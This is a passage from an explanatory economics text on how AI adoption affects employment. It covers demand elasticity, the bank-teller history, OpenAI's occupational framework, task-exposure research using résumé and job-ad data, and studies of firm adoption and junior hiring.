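Then the other nine firms adopt AI too. No firm is now cheaper than the rest, so the market elasticity applies to all of them, and each needs 8.5 bookkeepers. Employment at the first adopter rises from 10 to 13.3 and then falls to 8.5, while the town's total falls from 100 to 98 and then to 85. A study that compared the adopter with its rivals during the first stage would find that AI created jobs. This is one reason headcount growth at firms that adopt AI does not show that the occupation is growing.

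The chance to take customers from rivals also gives firms a reason to automate more. In the model from *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates gains market share if AI produces more per task than a worker does. A monopolist gets no such benefit because it has no rivals. But when all competing firms automate more for this reason, none ends up with a larger share. Automation also destroys some demand, and each of the N firms bears only 1/N of that loss. Better AI therefore widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them and their workers together. Better AI can still benefit consumers, because their money buys more.

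### Cloth, steel and cars

Elasticities can also change as a product gets cheaper. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and jobs*, used two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries to explain why manufacturing employment grew along with productivity for a century or more before further productivity gains brought job losses. Bessen attributes the change to demand, which was highly elastic at first and later became satiated. When cloth gets cheaper, a family with one set of clothes will buy more, but once its wardrobes are full, it will spend the savings on something else.

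The same technical progress can then have opposite effects on employment at different times. Suppose that three generations of AI each cut the labour needed for a set of accounts by 20% and the price by 12%, while the elasticity of demand falls from 3 to 1.75 to 0.5. The first would raise the number of bookkeepers from ten to 11.7, and the second would leave it there. The third would bring it back to ten, so someone who forecast its effect from that of the first would get the direction wrong.

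Textiles, steel and cars are a favourable sample, because all three became mass-market products. Demand for something that most businesses already buy, such as basic bookkeeping, may be closer to the late stage of Bessen's history than to the early one. But many small firms might want monthly financial advice that they can't afford today. The elasticity of demand depends heavily on whether the bookkeeper's product is the accounts or financial advice, and a historical average doesn't settle that question.

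### Bank tellers and cash machines

The best-known example from services is the bank teller. The first US cash machine dates from 1969, and there were about 100,000 by 1990 and 400,000 by the mid-2010s. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) reports, using Bessen's data, that the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly over the same period. Banks could run a branch with fewer tellers, so they opened more branches. Tellers also spent less time on cash and more on customers' financial problems, which is broadly consistent with the focus effect.

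New bank branches usually get slightly too much credit for preserving teller jobs. According to ATM Marketplace, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes imply 7% fewer tellers in urban branches. The number of branches would have had to rise by 54% to make up for the smaller staffs. New branches therefore offset most of the loss, and any growth in the total number of tellers over those years came from outside urban branches.

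Lower costs were only part of the reason banks opened more branches. Many states relaxed their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, and banks were taking business from other lenders, as in the example of the ten bookkeeping firms. The Federal Reserve Board found that much of the growth in commercial bank branches replaced branches of savings associations, and that the combined number of branches grew by only 12%. The US population grew by 21% between 1988 and 2005, so the number of branches per person probably fell.

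Teller employment later fell from about half a million in 2016 to 339,200 in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects a further 13% drop by 2035, partly because mobile and online banking give customers fewer reasons to visit a branch. The Richmond Fed's *Branch Banking* describes how branch closures spiked once depositors realised they didn't need to bank locally. *The Decline of Bank Branching*, which examined openings and closings from 2001 to 2023, adds that the pandemic sped up closures by making people rely more on digital services.

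Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, but phone apps made many visits unnecessary. Nobody could have predicted the apps from even a perfect estimate of how many more branches banks would open as costs fell. Similarly, if software became good enough for clients to keep their own books, the bookkeeping firm might lose work no matter how much it cut its price.

### Missing price data

Imas and Shukla's argument implies that any forecast needs the elasticity of demand, but nobody has measured it for most services. *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data. To help forecast jobs, such data would have to cover how buyers respond to prices across the whole economy, not just in a few well-studied markets.

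Demand for groceries is easy to study because supermarket tills record the price and quantity of every item. Demand for services is much harder to study. A bookkeeping firm may charge each client a different fee, and "a set of accounts" can take an hour for a café and a month for a factory. When a building company employs its own bookkeeper, the work has no price to record.

Even with good records, economists can estimate an elasticity only if prices change for a reason unrelated to demand. If accountants charge more in tax season because they are busy, the data will show high prices alongside high volumes, which could be misread as evidence that raising prices increases demand. AI may create some of the price changes economists need by cutting costs at some firms before others, but they can use those changes only if someone records the prices.

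### OpenAI's four groups of jobs

Without such data, OpenAI used its language model GPT-5.4 to estimate each occupation's demand elasticity and "human necessity". Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, combined these estimates with the 2023 technical exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to sort more than 900 US occupations.

A job has human necessity if a person is hard to remove from it even when AI can do much of the thinking. The reason can be physical, as for nurses at a bedside, or regulatory, as for court reporters, who must certify each transcript by law in most places. It can also be relational, when the value of the service depends on trust, care or teaching. A mere preference for dealing with people does not count, so customer service representatives have no human necessity under this definition. Human necessity does not guarantee employment, however. Even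 where the law requires a lawyer, there will be fewer lawyers if each can handle twice as many cases and demand barely grows.

The model estimated the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output from a description of the occupation and its tasks. Elasticity here meant how much more of that output customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10% and quality stayed the same. Estimated demand was among the least elastic for firefighters and among the most elastic for graphic designers and software developers.

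Under the framework, occupations where AI can do relatively little should see less immediate change. Where AI can do a lot, an occupation may grow if the extra demand outweighs the labour saved. Otherwise, it is likely to reorganise if human necessity is strong, and is at higher risk of automation if human necessity is weak. The table gives each group's share of jobs and two measures of exposure as a share of working time. Theoretical exposure is what AI could do, and realised exposure is the part that shows up in ChatGPT conversations.

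| Group | Share of US jobs | Theoretical exposure | Realised exposure | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | +0.3 points |
| May grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | +0.6 points |

Richmond states that the groups "are not job-loss forecasts" and calls elasticity the least directly observed part of the framework. The 18% is therefore the share of jobs in occupations that deserve close watching, not an estimate of how many jobs will be lost or when. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) puts data-entry clerks, telemarketers and some bookkeeping roles in that group.

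### How far to trust the estimated elasticities

The framework improves on exposure scores by accounting for demand, and it can place two jobs with 70% exposure in different groups. But its results depend on estimated elasticities, and there are few measured ones to check them against. Richmond considers the estimates largely consistent with published research, although in one of the examples given, the model's figures for teachers are 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers found 0.72.

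Richmond also reports "minimal correlation" between exposure and elasticity, without giving a figure. If this is right, knowing that AI can do most of a job is almost no help in predicting whether cheaper output would bring in more work, and ranking jobs by exposure alone will mix growing occupations with shrinking ones. However, a language model that guessed elasticities at random would also produce a correlation near zero, so the result depends on how accurate the elasticity estimates are.

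The estimate that 12% of jobs may grow could be too high. If productivity rises by 10%, labour makes up 60% of cost and firms pass all the savings on to customers, the price elasticity of demand must exceed 1.7 for employment to grow. Richmond plots the estimated elasticities on a scale that ends at 1.8, so lower prices alone would create jobs in very few occupations with that cost structure. The framework can still predict growth in more of them because its estimates of extra demand also allow for better quality, faster service and wider access. Those effects are plausible but even harder to measure than the response to price.

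A later version, *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026), uses demand estimates redone for 2,609 European occupations. The median elasticity was about 0.7, too low to offset the labour saved. The four shares, in the table's order, were 14%, 27%, 12% and 47%. There was no separate data on pass-through, so the estimates of job growth depend on a guess about how much of the saving firms would pass on to customers.

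The European version also gives travel agents as an example of an occupation where lower prices expand demand. That may be true of the planning that travel agents do today, but many had already lost their jobs because online booking let customers do much of the work themselves. An elasticity measures how customers respond to a cheaper service, but customers may instead stop needing the service, as with bank tellers.

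Richmond treats ChatGPT use as evidence for the framework because realised exposure is more than three times as high in the high-risk group as in the group with less immediate change. This mostly confirms that people use AI where it can do more of the work. Use is almost the same in the high-risk group (23.8%) as in the group that may grow (22.7%), although the framework implies opposite effects on their employment. The usage data support the exposure part of the framework but do not test the demand part.

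Changes in unemployment do not yet distinguish the three exposed groups either. Unemployment rose by 0.3 points in each of them, and by twice as much in the group that the framework predicted would change least. OpenAI points out that many other things affect unemployment, and that AI's effects may appear first in hiring, pay or entry-level jobs. A better test of the demand estimates would follow prices and volumes in a few exposed services as AI cuts their costs, then compare the growth in sales with the model's prediction.

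## How tasks can be replaced while a firm's employment holds up

AI can take over part of a job without reducing the number of people a firm employs, if workers turn to other tasks or the firm grows. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of each effect at publicly traded US companies between 2014 and 2023. Firms demanded less of the work that their AI could do, but the offsetting effects were nearly as large, so AI had little net effect on the mix of occupations.

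### What résumés reveal about a firm's AI

Companies rarely publish which AI systems they use, but the people who build those systems describe them on their online résumés to help them find their next job. Hampole and colleagues searched LinkedIn profiles, collected by the data company Revelio Labs, for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural net". They then used a language model, Llama 3.1, to identify what each AI system was for. One JPMorgan employee, for example, had worked on models that forecast risk and fraud in car, credit card and home lending. In total, they found more than a million AI applications across about 560,000 positions.

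The next step was to work out which tasks each application resembles. Software converted every application and every O*NET task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The lending application came closest to a task of credit analysts, preparing reports on the risk of lending money. The researchers counted an application as relevant to a task if the pair was among the most similar 5% of all pairs. For each firm and year, they calculated

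task exposure = AI applications relevant to the task ÷ all the firm's AI applications

They then multiplied this share by the logarithm of one plus the number of applications, so that exposure is higher at firms that build more AI.

This measure differs between firms, unlike the scores for whole occupations. At JPMorgan, accountants who look for fraud in financial data are exposed to AI through the firm's fraud-detection systems, while Walmart's purchasing managers are exposed through its forecasting systems.

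The résumé measure misses any AI that a firm buys from a supplier. Hampole and colleagues defend it with survey data showing that 49% of intensive AI users, employing 77% of the workers at such firms, did their own AI research and development. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18% of all firms using AI, employing about half of the workers at those firms, did such research in-house. The résumé measure closely matches a Census Bureau survey of AI use, with a correlation of 0.9 across groups of firms of similar size and industry. This suggests that the measure correctly identifies which kinds of firm use AI, but not that it captures the tasks affected by bought software.

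### From similar text to less human work

A match between the descriptions of an AI application and a task doesn't show whether the AI replaces the worker or helps them. Software that forecasts credit risk could write an analyst's report or help the analyst write a better one. To find out which was more common, Hampole and colleagues examined the skills that firms asked for in 14 million job advertisements and linked those skills to tasks using the same kind of text matching.

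When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, the share of advertised skills tied to that task fell by about 2% over the next five years. The estimate compares tasks within the same occupation, firm and year, and removes each task's trend across the economy, so a general fall in demand for credit analysts can't explain it. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, put the effect at 4.5%.

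This is reasonable evidence that AI replaced some human work, and Hampole and colleagues then assume that exposure means substitution. But employers may also stop mentioning a skill in advertisements because they take it for granted or have moved the work to another department or a contractor. The 2% also measures a change in what employers ask for, not in the hours workers spend on the task.

### Two jobs with the same average exposure

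If AI replaces work, the effect on a job depends on how many of its tasks AI takes over. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which displaced operators, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The operators had few other tasks to turn to, while economists who no longer file expense reports can spend more time on research.

Hampole and colleagues describe each job with two numbers. Let e₁ to eₙ be the exposures of its n tasks, and w₁ to wₙ the tasks' importance weights, which add up to 1. Then

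mean exposure m = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

concentration C = w₁(e₁ − m)² + w₂(e₂ − m)² + … + wₙ(eₙ − m)²

Concentration is the variance of exposure across tasks. It is zero if all tasks are equally exposed, and it rises as a few tasks account for more of the exposure. The table compares two hypothetical jobs with five equally important tasks each.

| Job | Exposure of the five tasks | Mean | Concentration |
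|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly exposed | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Exposed in two tasks | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

These jobs have the same average exposure, but they are not equally threatened. A worker in the evenly exposed job has no unaffected task to move to, while a worker in the other job has three. As in the O-ring model, the benefit comes from spending the freed time on the remaining tasks.

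Concentration also depends on how the task list divides the work. Suppose the second job's list merged one exposed task and one unexposed task into a single task with an exposure of 0.5 and twice the weight. Mean exposure would still be 0.4, but concentration would fall from 0.24 to 0.14, even though the work is the same. Hampole and colleagues use the same O*NET tasks for everyone in an occupation, whereas *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) measures the variance for individual roles.

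### How exposure changes demand for a job

In the model, a firm can use labour or software for each task, and better AI makes the software for some tasks cheaper. Workers then decide how to divide their time. For one job at one firm,

change in employment ≈ −a × m + b × C + effect of the firm's growth + economy-wide effects

Here m and C are the mean and the concentration of the fall in software prices across the job's tasks. The two coefficients are

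a = ζs(ν − χ) ÷ [ζ + νs + χ(1 − s)]

b = (ζ ÷ 2β) × {βs(ν − ψ) ÷ [1 − β + β(νs + ψ(1 − s))]}²

where

- s is software's share of the cost of a task;
- ν is how easily software can replace labour within a task;
- χ is how easily the firm can replace one occupation's work with another's;
- ψ is how easily more of one task can make up for less of another;
- ζ is how strongly the number of people willing to do the job responds to its pay;
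- β, between 0 and 1, is how quickly extra time on a task loses its value.

The first coefficient combines two opposite effects of cheaper software. The firm needs less labour for a given amount of the occupation's work, but it uses more of that work because the work has become cheaper. Mean exposure reduces employment if the first effect is stronger, which happens when ν is larger than χ. The second coefficient contains a square, so concentration can never reduce employment in this model. Concentration raises employment most when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because the unexposed tasks then become more valuable.

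This example takes ν = 3, χ = 2, ψ = 0.5, ζ = 1 and β = 0.5 from an illustration in the paper and assumes that software makes up 30% of the cost of each task. That makes a about 0.09 and b about 0.11. Software for a task becomes about a third cheaper at an exposure of 0.4 and 63% cheaper at an exposure of 1. Before counting any growth in the firm, employment would fall by 3.6% in the evenly exposed job and by 1.0% in the job with two exposed tasks. These values are illustrative, and the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes.

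The growth term applies to every job at the firm, exposed or not. AI lowers the firm's costs and may help it create new products, so the firm sells more and needs more staff of all kinds. Lower costs have this effect if customers switch between firms more easily than the firm can substitute one occupation for another.

### University hiring as an instrument

A simple comparison of firms with more and less AI would be misleading because firms that build AI are larger, are more productive and pay better. Large firms tend to grow slowly, which could hide a benefit from AI, while good management could exaggerate it. Firms may also aim AI at jobs they find hard to fill.

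Hampole and colleagues therefore used an instrument based on the universities from which each firm had hired in the past:

predicted AI share = sum over universities of (share of the firm's staff who came from that university in 2005–2009) × (share of its graduates at other firms who build AI)

They illustrate this with State Street and BNY Mellon, two large financial firms in the same line of business. State Street mostly hired from universities in Massachusetts, while BNY Mellon hired from Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If the Massachusetts universities later produced more AI specialists, State Street could recruit them more easily. State Street's hiring habits formed before modern AI tools spread, so those habits are unlikely to be a response to the tools.

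Suppose 2% of one university's graduates build AI, and 0.5% of another's. If a firm takes 60% of its staff from the first university and 40% from the second, the predicted share of its staff who build AI is 1.4%. With the proportions reversed, the share is 1.1%. The researchers multiply this share by the firm's number of employees to predict how much AI it will build, then compare growth at firms with high and low predictions.

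This deals with how much AI a firm builds, but not with which jobs it applies the AI to. To address the choice of jobs, Hampole and colleagues replaced each job's exposure to its own firm's AI with the job's exposure to the AI that all other firms built. If a bank automates a job because it can't find staff, that decision does not affect the exposure used for that bank.

### The size of each effect

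The table shows how employment in a job changes over five years when each measure rises by one standard deviation. The estimates for mean exposure and concentration come from comparing jobs within the same firm, but the estimate for the firm's AI use has to come from comparing different firms.

| Measure | With the instrument | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure of the job | −14.5% | −8% |
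| Concentration of exposure | +7.5% | +2% |
| The firm's AI use | +20% | +10% to +11% |

A fall of 14.5% is relative to the job's starting share of the firm's staff, so a job that made up 10% of staff would shrink to about 8.6%.

All three effects have the signs the model predicts, but their sizes depend heavily on the instrument. One standard deviation of concentration offsets about half of the loss from one standard deviation of mean exposure with the instrument, but only about a quarter without it. Hampole and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement error. Many firms have only a few AI applications, so estimates of their concentration are noisy, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. This explanation is plausible, but it means the evidence for a large offset relies on the university data.

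The instrument would be invalid if firms that hire from places such as Stanford or MIT grow faster because they are better firms. To check this, Hampole and colleagues removed the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 firms that employed the most, and the technology industries. Mean exposure still reduced employment by 9% to 19%, and concentration still raised it by 4% to 11%, depending on the other controls. The effect of a firm's AI use on employment in its jobs was less robust, falling from about 20% to between 8% and 11%. The paper's first version used a different instrument, based on which other companies a firm hires from, and produced similar estimates for mean exposure and concentration (14% and 8%).

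In a separate analysis of whole firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised revenue growth over five years by 9.7 percentage points and employment growth by 6.8 points. Revenue growth rose more than employment growth, as it should if AI makes workers more productive, but the firms still employed more people than they would have without AI.

These percentages don't apply directly to the two five-task jobs above. Real exposure is much less lopsided than in that example, so at a typical firm in the data, the gap in concentration between the two jobs would be more than 15 standard deviations.

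### Which occupations gained and lost

AI exposure in these data rises with pay and peaks around the 90th percentile. Mean exposure alone would have reduced the best-paid occupations' share of employment by about 7% over five years. But these occupations also have more concentrated exposure, and their employers use more AI. Within firms, employment in jobs at the 90th percentile of pay fell on net by about 3.1% relative to the lowest-paid jobs. When Hampole and colleagues also counted the faster growth of firms that use AI, the highly exposed, well-paid jobs slightly increased their share of total employment.

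The next table splits the effect on several occupational groups into its three parts. All figures are percentage changes over five years relative to the average for all jobs, and may not add up because of rounding.

| Occupational group | Mean exposure | Concentration | Employers' AI use | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | −9.8 | +5.9 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| Architecture and engineering | −6.6 | +2.5 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
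| Management | −2.1 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Office and administrative | +3.1 | −2.5 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Legal | +10.9 | −6.3 | +2.9 | +7.6 |
| Food preparation and serving | +13.3 | −6.4 | −11.4 | −4.6 |

Food preparation has almost no exposure to AI, which helps it in the first column. It still lost more than any other group, because restaurants and similar employers rarely build AI and so grew more slowly than firms that do. Suppose an insurer that uses AI and a restaurant chain that doesn't each employ 100 people, and 60 of the chain's staff are cooks. If the insurer grows to 110 people and the chain stays the same size, cooks fall from 30% of the two firms' jobs to 28.6%, a relative drop of almost 5%, even though no cook has lost a job and AI has done none of the cooking.

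The office and administrative group, which includes bookkeeping clerks, gained slightly, while the business and financial group, which includes accountants, lost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects the opposite for clerks and accountants. The groups are too broad to show what happened to either occupation, but the contrast suggests that the type of AI matters. The most common applications in these data analysed business information and made predictions, which is closer to an accountant's work than to a clerk's.

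These results describe how employment is divided between jobs. The method removes anything that affected the whole economy in a given year, so it cannot show whether AI created or destroyed jobs overall. Firms that use AI may also have grown partly by taking customers from rivals, as in the example of the town with ten bookkeeping firms.

Together, task exposure and employers' AI use account for about 14% of the variation in how occupations' shares of employment changed (16% in the paper's conclusion). Roughly half of that comes from task exposure and half from which firms employ the occupation. This is a substantial share for one technology, but about 85% of the variation has other causes. The estimate also comes from fitting past changes, and a forecast would probably do worse.

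### AI before and after chatbots

The data end in 2023, so they mostly cover AI that predicts and classifies rather than generates text. Legal occupations gained 7.6% partly because the earlier technology could do little of their work, so we can't use that gain to predict what will happen now that language models can draft contracts and summarise cases. Hampole and colleagues expect the same three forces to operate with generative AI, but on different tasks. They also left computer and mathematical occupations out of the employment estimates, because people in those jobs often build or maintain the AI. The estimates therefore exclude programmers, who have the highest observed exposure to Claude.

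The sample also covers only publicly traded companies, and LinkedIn overrepresents professionals and underrepresents manual workers. Reweighting the occupational groups to match their shares of US employment changed the results little. But small firms are less likely to adopt AI, so the effects across the whole economy may be smaller than these estimates.

A follow-up study by Chequer and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, complicates the assumption that AI replaces workers whose tasks are similar to what it does. They linked a Census Bureau survey of AI adoption to US tax records and studied firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, using the same kind of text similarity to find the most exposed tenth of workers. After adoption, these workers' wages grew 2% to 3% more than their less exposed colleagues' wages. They were also no more likely to drop to very low earnings, which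 the researchers used as a sign of layoffs.

In Hampole and colleagues' model, pay and employment in a job rise and fall together, so AI that reduced demand for exposed workers should also have held down their pay. One explanation is that many of these workers had concentrated exposure and became more valuable in their other tasks. Another is that AI often helped with the similar tasks instead of doing them. Chequer and colleagues did not separate mean exposure from concentration, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

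The wage gains were larger in occupations where adopters tended to do their own AI research. Studying only in-house AI may therefore overstate the benefits of AI that firms buy ready-made. Although wages rose on average, exposed workers' wages at firms that were cutting staff were roughly 6% to 7% lower two years after adoption.

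## Which firms adopt AI and what happens to their staff

Two accounting firms with identical staff have the same exposure score, even if one has rebuilt its bookkeeping around AI and the other has never paid for any. Knowing more about the firms does little to help predict which ones encourage chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their employers' chatbot policies. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement among employers of people in the same occupation.

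### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of US firms that use AI range from under 20% to nearly 80%. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) compares several of them. The Census Bureau's regular business survey put the share at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. A survey of US executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put it at about 78% in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports 69% across the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, based on responses from nearly 6,000 executives.

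Part of the gap comes from counting firms instead of workers. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 110. If only the largest uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% of firms, but 55% of employees work for an adopter. In a special Census Bureau survey conducted from November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*).

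That still leaves a large gap, probably due in part to the wording of the questions. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, so a builder that used it only to write advertisements could answer no. The question now covers any business function. A separate Census survey asks about AI in a firm's "processes or methods", and Chequer and colleagues report that only 2.9% to 4.6% of firms said yes in its rounds up to 2023. An executive who knows that a few employees use ChatGPT may count the whole firm as a user. Bonney and colleagues found employees using AI for work at 23% of firms, including some that had not adopted it, while 18% of firms used it in a business function.

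For forecasting jobs, the share of workers at firms that adopt AI is more useful than the share of firms that adopt it, but neither measures how much AI those firms use. Of the adopting firms that Bonney and colleagues studied, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives regularly used AI themselves, but that average use was only an hour and a half a week. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US executives and describe adoption as widespread but shallow at most firms, and as consisting mostly of subscriptions.

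### What it takes to adopt

Changing how a firm works to make use of AI can cost much more than a chatbot subscription. Suppose that connecting AI to the accounting software, tidying old records and training staff costs a bookkeeping firm $60,000, whatever its size. If AI saves 20% of the time of ten bookkeepers who each cost $50,000 a year, the freed time is worth $100,000 a year and the project pays for itself in about seven months. At a firm with two bookkeepers, that would take three years, by which time the software might be out of date.

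Adoption patterns fit this difference between cheap tools and expensive reorganisation. Humlum and Vestergaard found that large Danish firms were no more likely than small ones to encourage chatbot use, but were more likely to buy a company version. Kharazian and colleagues studied customers of Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company. These customers are not typical of US firms. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter only if it paid AI suppliers at least $100 a month for three months in a row. About 40% of firms with more than 250 employees had adopted AI, compared with roughly one in seven of those with fewer than ten. The information sector, which includes software companies, had the highest adoption rate, at 54%. The rate in construction was 15%.

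Firms face other obstacles besides money. Chequer and colleagues report that among firms that had tested AI, 10% said a lack of talent held back their use of it, 9% had trouble getting data, and 8% had trouble with data quality. Those percentages are low, but they leave out firms that never got as far as testing AI.

Workers also use chatbots more when their employers support it. In Danish workplaces where the employer encouraged chatbot use, provided chatbots and offered training, 93% of workers had used one for work, 28% did so every day, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Where the employer did none of these things, 41% had used one for work and 7% did so every day. Humlum and Vestergaard caution that encouragement changes who uses chatbots as well as how much they benefit, since it brings in people who previously saw less point in using them.

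A firm that adopts a major new technology first spends time and money on training, new procedures and mistakes. Its accounts show these as costs, not as an investment, so measured productivity may stagnate or fall before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A lack of visible effects after two years is therefore equally consistent with large effects later and with a technology that never delivers them.

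Baslandze and colleagues found a gap between the productivity gains executives perceived and the revenue their firms recorded, and they suspect that the revenue will come later. They also note that, unlike in earlier waves of technology, the typical firm in their survey had hardly increased its capital per worker. If firms adopt AI mostly through subscriptions, they can expand their use quickly, but they can also cancel.

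### Total headcount

Few firms report that AI has reduced their workforce. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI used it to help people with tasks, and only 2% reported reducing employment. Chequer and colleagues, whose data mostly predate chatbots, found that 83% of firms using AI reported no effect on the size of their workforce, 10% an increase and 6% a cut. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce their workforces by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees in the same study expected a rise of 0.5%.

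Baslandze and colleagues defend this approach in a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute. They argue that an executive can report AI's effect on employment, whereas a company's payroll also reflects many other shocks. But an executive may not think of an unfilled vacancy as a cut, and may not know what headcount would have been without AI. Bonney and colleagues found that using AI in business functions and investing in it were both associated with falling employment, even though few firms reported cuts. After accounting for those two factors, they found no such association for employees' own use of AI.

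Researchers compare adopters with other firms to estimate what would have happened without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to Danish administrative records, which contain everyone's monthly hours and earnings. They used difference-in-differences to compare workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that did not, before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. By December 2024, total hours had changed by about the same amount in both groups, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2%. Company chatbots and training made no detectable difference either.

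Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, got a different answer for the same country in *Prompting Change*. They matched official surveys of about 4,000 firms to monthly employment records that run into 2025. They compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry and size group that never did. After two years, employment at the adopters was about 8% below its earlier trend relative to the other firms. When they reweighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters more closely, the gap grew to about 14%.

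Employment rose in both groups, since a firm can fall below its earlier trend while still adding staff. For example, a firm that grew by 6% a year until 2022 and by 2% a year afterwards would be about 7% below its old trend after two years. If adopters had grown unusually fast before 2023 and then slowed down for reasons unrelated to AI, the method would count the slowdown as an effect of AI. Bonin and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing firms within narrow industries, but they can't remove it. Trend adjustment alone doesn't explain why the two Danish studies conflict, because Humlum and Vestergaard also allow for adopters' earlier trends in their main estimates.

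In the US, Kharazian and colleagues linked the payments that 21,559 firms made through Ramp to employment histories that Revelio Labs collected from online profiles. Over the two years after adopting AI, firms in the top third for AI spending per employee had 10.2% more staff than expected. The other adopters showed no significant change. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp and the third works for Revelio Labs, and both companies have a commercial interest in showing what their data can do. Ramp's customers are also businesses that buy AI.

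The 10.2% is based on far fewer than the 21,559 firms in the sample, because the main comparison leaves out the nearly 16,000 that never adopted AI. The 1,664 heavy spenders had an average of 27 employees before adoption, while the 3,969 lighter spenders had an average of 193. About 95% of the people who worked for an adopter were therefore at lighter spenders, where headcount did not detectably change.

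Even heavy spending on AI was modest. At $34 per employee per month, a firm with 27 employees paid about $900 a month, less than a tenth of one average salary there. A 10% rise in headcount would add almost three employees. Such small spending could have that effect if it let a small software company launch a product it could not otherwise have built, but it is at least as likely that companies about to expand also bought more AI.

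An instrumental variable can help separate these explanations. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the US. They used the adoption rate of comparable American firms to predict each European firm's adoption. A European manufacturer's imminent expansion cannot affect how much AI similar American manufacturers use, so it should not distort the result. Adoption raised labour productivity by 4% and did not reduce employment, so these firms must have produced about 4% more.

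The instrument would fail if something else, such as growing demand for their products, was changing for comparable US and European firms. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, and Aldasoro and colleagues attribute them to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker. Baslandze and colleagues found little capital deepening at the typical US firm, so the European result may reflect firms that invested in more than subscriptions.

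### Junior staff

A firm can keep its headcount steady and still stop hiring beginners. US payroll data show employment of workers aged 22 to 25 falling behind in occupations exposed to AI, but the payroll company doesn't disclose its clients' names, so researchers cannot check which of them use AI. Studies of firms that use AI can test whether those firms are responsible for such declines.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, searched almost 200 million US job advertisements for "GenAI integrators", their term for people hired to build generative AI into a firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for one by March 2025. Only 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had done so, but those firms accounted for 16% of employment in the data.

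Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022, according to the May 2026 version of the study. It then fell at adopters by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so. The decline in junior employment came mainly from adopters hiring fewer juniors. Fewer juniors also left these firms, but the drop in departures was too small to offset the drop in hiring.

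Two further results point to AI as the cause. Junior employment at adopters fell by about 7% more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, and tasks that AI can do disappeared from adopters' advertisements for junior jobs but not from those for senior jobs. The timing is harder to explain, because the decline began in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared and before some of the firms had advertised for an integrator. In a second comparison, which counts from each firm's first such advertisement, junior employment fell by 8% over eight quarters.

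Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. Hiring and training someone is a poor investment if the job will soon disappear, so a firm may cut hiring before it has any working AI. If the expectation is wrong, hiring could recover.

In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues also found that the shortfall at adopters fell mostly on workers under 30 and came from reduced hiring, not from people leaving. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same kind of decline in early-career jobs across several exposed occupations, but no sign that it was any larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. They could rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of staff at those workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so even the largest fall they could not rule out would lower the overall share by only

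0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

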